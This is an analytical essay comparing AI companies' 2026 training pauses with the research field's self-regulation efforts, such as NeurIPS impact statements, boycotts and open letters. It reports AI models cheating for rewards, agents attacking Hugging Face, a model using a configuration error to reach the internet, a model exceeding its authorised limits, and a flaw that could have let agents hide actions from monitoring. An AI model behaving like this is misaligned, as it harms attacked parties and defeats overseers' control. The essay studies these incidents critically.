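| Announced 31 August | Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks for the environments |
| September | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models | About 11 days |
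| October | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November to January | Anthropic | The main training run of its next model | At least six weeks |

Anthropic began its April freeze before it knew that its models had broken into anyone's systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that staff were producing environments faster than they could check them, and that models were learning to earn rewards by cheating. Some runs had also accidentally trained on a model's written reasoning, which may teach a model to hide its reasoning. During the freeze, staff flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and put them back only after fixing them. Two months earlier, the company had thrown away three days of training because a model had begun writing notes to a nonexistent reviewer.

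OpenAI's pauses began after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It immediately stopped the riskiest research runs and then let them resume one by one under tighter controls, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). On 7 August it decided that its unreleased Astra model might have reached "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The new safeguards include a monitoring system that uses about 20% as much compute as the activity it monitors. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) thought OpenAI had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million on compute to investigate the attack.

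None of this delayed the release of GPT-6 Astra for long. OpenAI restarted its largest reinforcement learning run on 28 August and began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

The September pause started when a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found, cut off internet access and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days. Meanwhile, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

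Anthropic's delay in November is different because it affects the main training run, which largely determines a model's capabilities. The company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary. Anthropic has also paused model launches, and it now waits 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it to make later models more capable.

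Dario Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in so close a race. OpenAI's best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose by about eight points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, six weeks of progress is roughly a point and a half. In May 2026, OpenAI led Google and Anthropic by about three points. By this rough measure, the delay sets Anthropic back by about half of OpenAI's lead, which is a real sacrifice but probably not ruinous.

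Nearly all these details come from the companies themselves. METR and another safety organisation, Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems in 2026 and found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations haven't checked this.

### A withdrawn pledge and a request for help

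Anthropic made these pauses after a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it wants in place as its models improve, took effect on 24 February 2026. The new version dropped the company's pledge to pause development if the safeguards weren't adequate. According to Semafor and Transformer, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company reasoned that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would carry on and set the pace.

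Later that year Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks anyway, although Amodei says leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. The old pledge would still have been useful, because outsiders could have used it to criticise Anthropic for not pausing. Now the company alone decides when a delay is necessary and how long it should last.

Many people who build frontier models shared the worry about stopping alone. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and its chief research officer Mark Chen, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Meta's Shengjia Zhao. They warned that automated AI research could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the results, and asked the US government to support international work on technical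 and political ways to control its pace.

The statement, which doesn't call for any company to slow down, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. That is weaker than saying that no company can. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, went further in a personal comment, writing that nobody was *willing* to stop alone. Within weeks, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced pauses without waiting for anyone else. But both companies paused to fix particular faults, and neither stopped long enough to show what would happen if it fell behind.

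Several signatories also had enough authority to slow their own companies. Asking the government for help was still reasonable, because a company that slows down alone reduces only its own contribution to the race. OpenAI had argued in June that decisions about the pace of AI shouldn't be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group", as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

### Amodei's essays and the replies

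In September, Amodei (2026) set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* and gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown how misaligned agents could work together. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for this forecast.

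He proposed three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step. He wrote that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

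Days before the essay appeared, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the resignation brought worries about safety into the mainstream. According to NDTV, Coxon left before his shares in the company had vested, so resigning may have cost him a lot of money. Anthropic hires far more people than it loses, so his departure had little effect on its staffing. The resignation may have influenced Amodei, but he doesn't give it as a reason for his proposal.

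The essay changed at least one competitor's policy. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit outside evaluators. Elon Musk, who leads xAI, replied "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that he didn't commit xAI to anything. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomes the two companies' commitment but says they haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

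Amodei thinks a careful developer can improve the rest of the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. He says those companies then usually become more interested in the same practices. He admits that this works best for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up everyone else. A fair account of Anthropic's influence would therefore include both the evaluators that OpenAI let in and the models that competitors built more quickly to keep up with Claude.

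Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". The US and China agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it doesn't limit anyone's training runs. Google also carried on, releasing four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Anthropic's delay doesn't seem to have slowed the frontier as a whole.

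### Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders

In November Amodei asked Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one. He also wanted mandatory risk assessments and independent tests that could block an unsafe model. Critics suspect that such rules would benefit the leading companies. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, told his followers that regulation for firms with large legal teams would let incumbents write the rules and shut others out. China's Global Times accused Amodei of seeking a "regulatory monopoly".

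Whether a slowdown helps the leaders stay ahead depends on who has to slow down. When Anthropic delays a model alone, its competitors gain six weeks. If every developer has to wait, their ranking is more likely to stay the same, and Amodei argues that coordination would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rule that applied only to models that advance the frontier, as Anthropic's 14-day wait does, would let companies further behind catch up. Audits would probably make catching up harder, because a small company would have to pay for them out of a much smaller income.

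Other critics doubt that Anthropic wants to slow down at all. In June, when the company suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said, "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down" (Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*). Anthropic's later delay of its next frontier model is some evidence against him. But the company announced the delay less than two weeks after its shares began trading, and they rose about 9% on the day of the announcement, according to Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. One day's trading proves little about Anthropic's motives, but investors evidently didn't punish the company for waiting.

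Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", largely because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

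### The NeurIPS impact statements

The machine learning field's most direct attempt to change its own behaviour began in 2020, when the organisers of the NeurIPS conference required every paper to include a statement about the work's ethical aspects and possible effects on society. Researchers submitting theoretical papers could say they foresaw no such effects. The organisers said they wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement.

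Reviewers could separately flag a paper for an ethics review. According to the conference's programme chairs, 13 of more than 9,000 submissions went through such a review, and the conference rejected four on ethical grounds. A conference can refuse work that it considers harmful, but this one rarely did so in 2020.

*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2022) collected the statements from all the accepted papers and examined how far they discussed harms as well as benefits. It concluded that the conference needed to give authors better incentives and clearer guidance. This makes sense, because an author who described a serious danger gained nothing by it and could get into trouble with reviewers.

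In 2021 NeurIPS made the compulsory statement optional and introduced a checklist that included whether authors had discussed potential negative effects. The new rules were stricter in one respect, because ethics reviewers could now recommend rejection under published guidelines.

In *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022) studied 231 impact statements from the 2021 conference to see whom the authors expected to prevent harm. Some authors accepted part of the responsibility, while others left it to the practitioners who would apply a method or the people who would use it. The engineers whom Widder and Nafus interviewed similarly passed responsibility along the supply chain.

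Leaving practitioners to deal with misuse can be sensible when a method is general and its inventor can't foresee its uses, but less so when the inventor knows more about its dangers than practitioners do. In that case, the statement would have been a good place to explain those dangers. The rule did make thousands of people write something about consequences, but there is no good evidence that it changed what frontier developers trained or released.

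### Two boycotts in 2018

Researchers have also tried refusing to cooperate. In April 2018 Tom Dietterich of Oregon State University organised a pledge not to write, review or edit for *Nature Machine Intelligence*, a new journal that planned to charge readers. Machine learning researchers were used to publishing for free, and more than 3,000 people signed. The journal started anyway in January 2019 and is still running. The publisher needed only a small part of the field to cooperate, so the signatories could not stop it by withholding their own papers.

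An earlier protest was more successful. In 2001 about 40 editors resigned from the journal *Machine Learning* to support a free alternative, the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*, which became one of the field's leading journals. The editors succeeded partly because they could provide a replacement themselves.

The second boycott of 2018 targeted KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. In a letter organised by Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales, more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries said they would stop working with anyone at KAIST until its president promised that the centre wouldn't develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president gave the assurance almost immediately, and the researchers called off the boycott within about a week.

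KAIST kept the centre and said it had never intended to build such weapons, so the boycott may have prevented very little. Even so, 50 people got a clearer result than 3,000. They had one target, made a specific request that was easy to grant, and could withhold collaboration that a research university values. A demand that OpenAI stop training its next model would also be specific and have one target, but the company would have to give up a great deal to meet it, and the people making the demand would not have the same leverage.

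### Letters about frontier AI

In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter calling on developers not to train anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. It eventually collected more than 30,000 signatures, including those of prominent academics, but no major developer announced a pause in response. Amodei says in his September essay that a pause made little sense then, because no one could have learned much about controlling dangerous models from models that weak.

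An October 2026 letter made narrower demands. dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* reports that 463 experts from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, wanted models capable of hacking to be kept off outside networks by default. They also called for an international body to set containment standards and for developers to report failures to it. OpenAI had already blocked internet access when it resumed training on 1 October, so the letter can't have been the reason.

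The European Commission's Henna Virkkunen responded that the AI Act already gave enough protection, while Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, was discussing an international council, according to the Russian report *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026). Yann LeCun, who didn't sign, described the break-ins as engineering failures, not evidence of an existential threat. Isolation is also a remedy for bad engineering, so one can accept his description and still want models kept offline.

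Mathematicians have tried something more like a boycott. In September an advisory group asked OpenAI to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on models that outside researchers couldn't use. On 6 October the company published 722 papers written by such a model. More than 1,000 mathematicians have since joined an association whose "vegetarian" members refuse to work for or with AI companies or to write papers with chatbots. Its "vegan" members keep AI out of their research entirely. Sam Raskin of Yale, who took the vegetarian pledge, complains in *Plus de mille mathématiciens s'engagent à ne pas utiliser l'IA* (2026) that some leaders of the discipline quietly take money from Anthropic or OpenAI.

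### Comparing the two records

| Action | Request | Who complied | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Nature Machine Intelligence* boycott, 2018 | Don't write, review or edit for the journal | Over 3,000 signatories | The journal started anyway |
| KAIST boycott, 2018 | Promise not to build certain weapons | KAIST, within days | A public promise; the centre stayed open |
| NeurIPS statements, 2020 | Describe the effects of your own work | Most authors | A checklist replaced the rule a year later |
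| Pause letter, 2023 | Stop the largest training runs for six months | No major developer | More public debate |
| Containment letter, 2026 | Keep models that can hack offline by default | OpenAI partly, but beforehand | Nothing clearly due to the letter |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses, 2026 | Stop risky runs and fix them | Their own staff | Better isolation and monitoring, delays of weeks |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | US help in creating ways to slow the frontier | Not the US government so far | No common limit on pace |
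| Amodei's first step, 2026 | Give outside evaluators employee-like access | Anthropic and OpenAI in part | Evaluators work inside the companies |

Both groups have been best at changing what they run themselves, such as the field's conferences and journals or the developers' training runs. Neither has persuaded everyone at the frontier to slow down. Judged by the size of the changes, the developers have shown far more power over frontier AI, because stopping one large training run affects it much more than adding a paragraph to a paper.

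The table may slightly understate the field's influence, because researchers' effect on a developer is harder to see than a pause. OpenAI's new monitoring system may well use ideas from academic papers, and many of the staff who designed it trained at universities. This influence makes safer development possible, but it doesn't let academics decide when OpenAI should stop.

### Acting under pressure

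Most of the developers' pauses followed embarrassing incidents. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible, and Anthropic searched for break-ins by its models only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic was also facing a federal investigation when it announced its delay in November. Amodei says that no security incident prompted the delay, but it's impossible to know whether Anthropic would have delayed without the incidents and the investigation.

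Anthropic's interventions in February and April are better evidence that a developer can act without outside pressure, because hardly anyone outside the company could have known about the problems. It still had a commercial reason to fix them, since a model that learns to cheat is a worse product. Anthropic's account of the interventions dates from 31 August, after the break-ins had become public and the company had a strong reason to show that it had been careful.

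The machine learning field needed less outside pressure to act than the companies did. No regulator made NeurIPS ask for impact statements, and the researchers who boycotted KAIST weren't responding to a scandal of their own. The sacrifices were also much smaller, since writing a paragraph takes an author an hour or so, while a delay can make a developer fall behind its competitors.

Outside pressure doesn't weaken the claim that the developers were *able* to act. A company that can stop a training run after an attack could also have stopped it before, so OpenAI can't say that competition made a two-week pause impossible. The pressure does suggest that being able to act is a poor guide to what developers will do when nobody is watching. Whether any of them could sustain a year-long pause is unknown, because none has tried.

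The field's poor record at the frontier is weaker evidence that it couldn't do more. Researchers have written letters to the labs, but they have never refused in large numbers to work for them, which would put more pressure on the labs because they need the researchers' labour. If enough researchers could organise such a refusal, failing to try would be the kind of omission Held had in mind. But the queue of young PhDs at OpenAI's booth in Seoul gives reason to doubt that enough of them would join.
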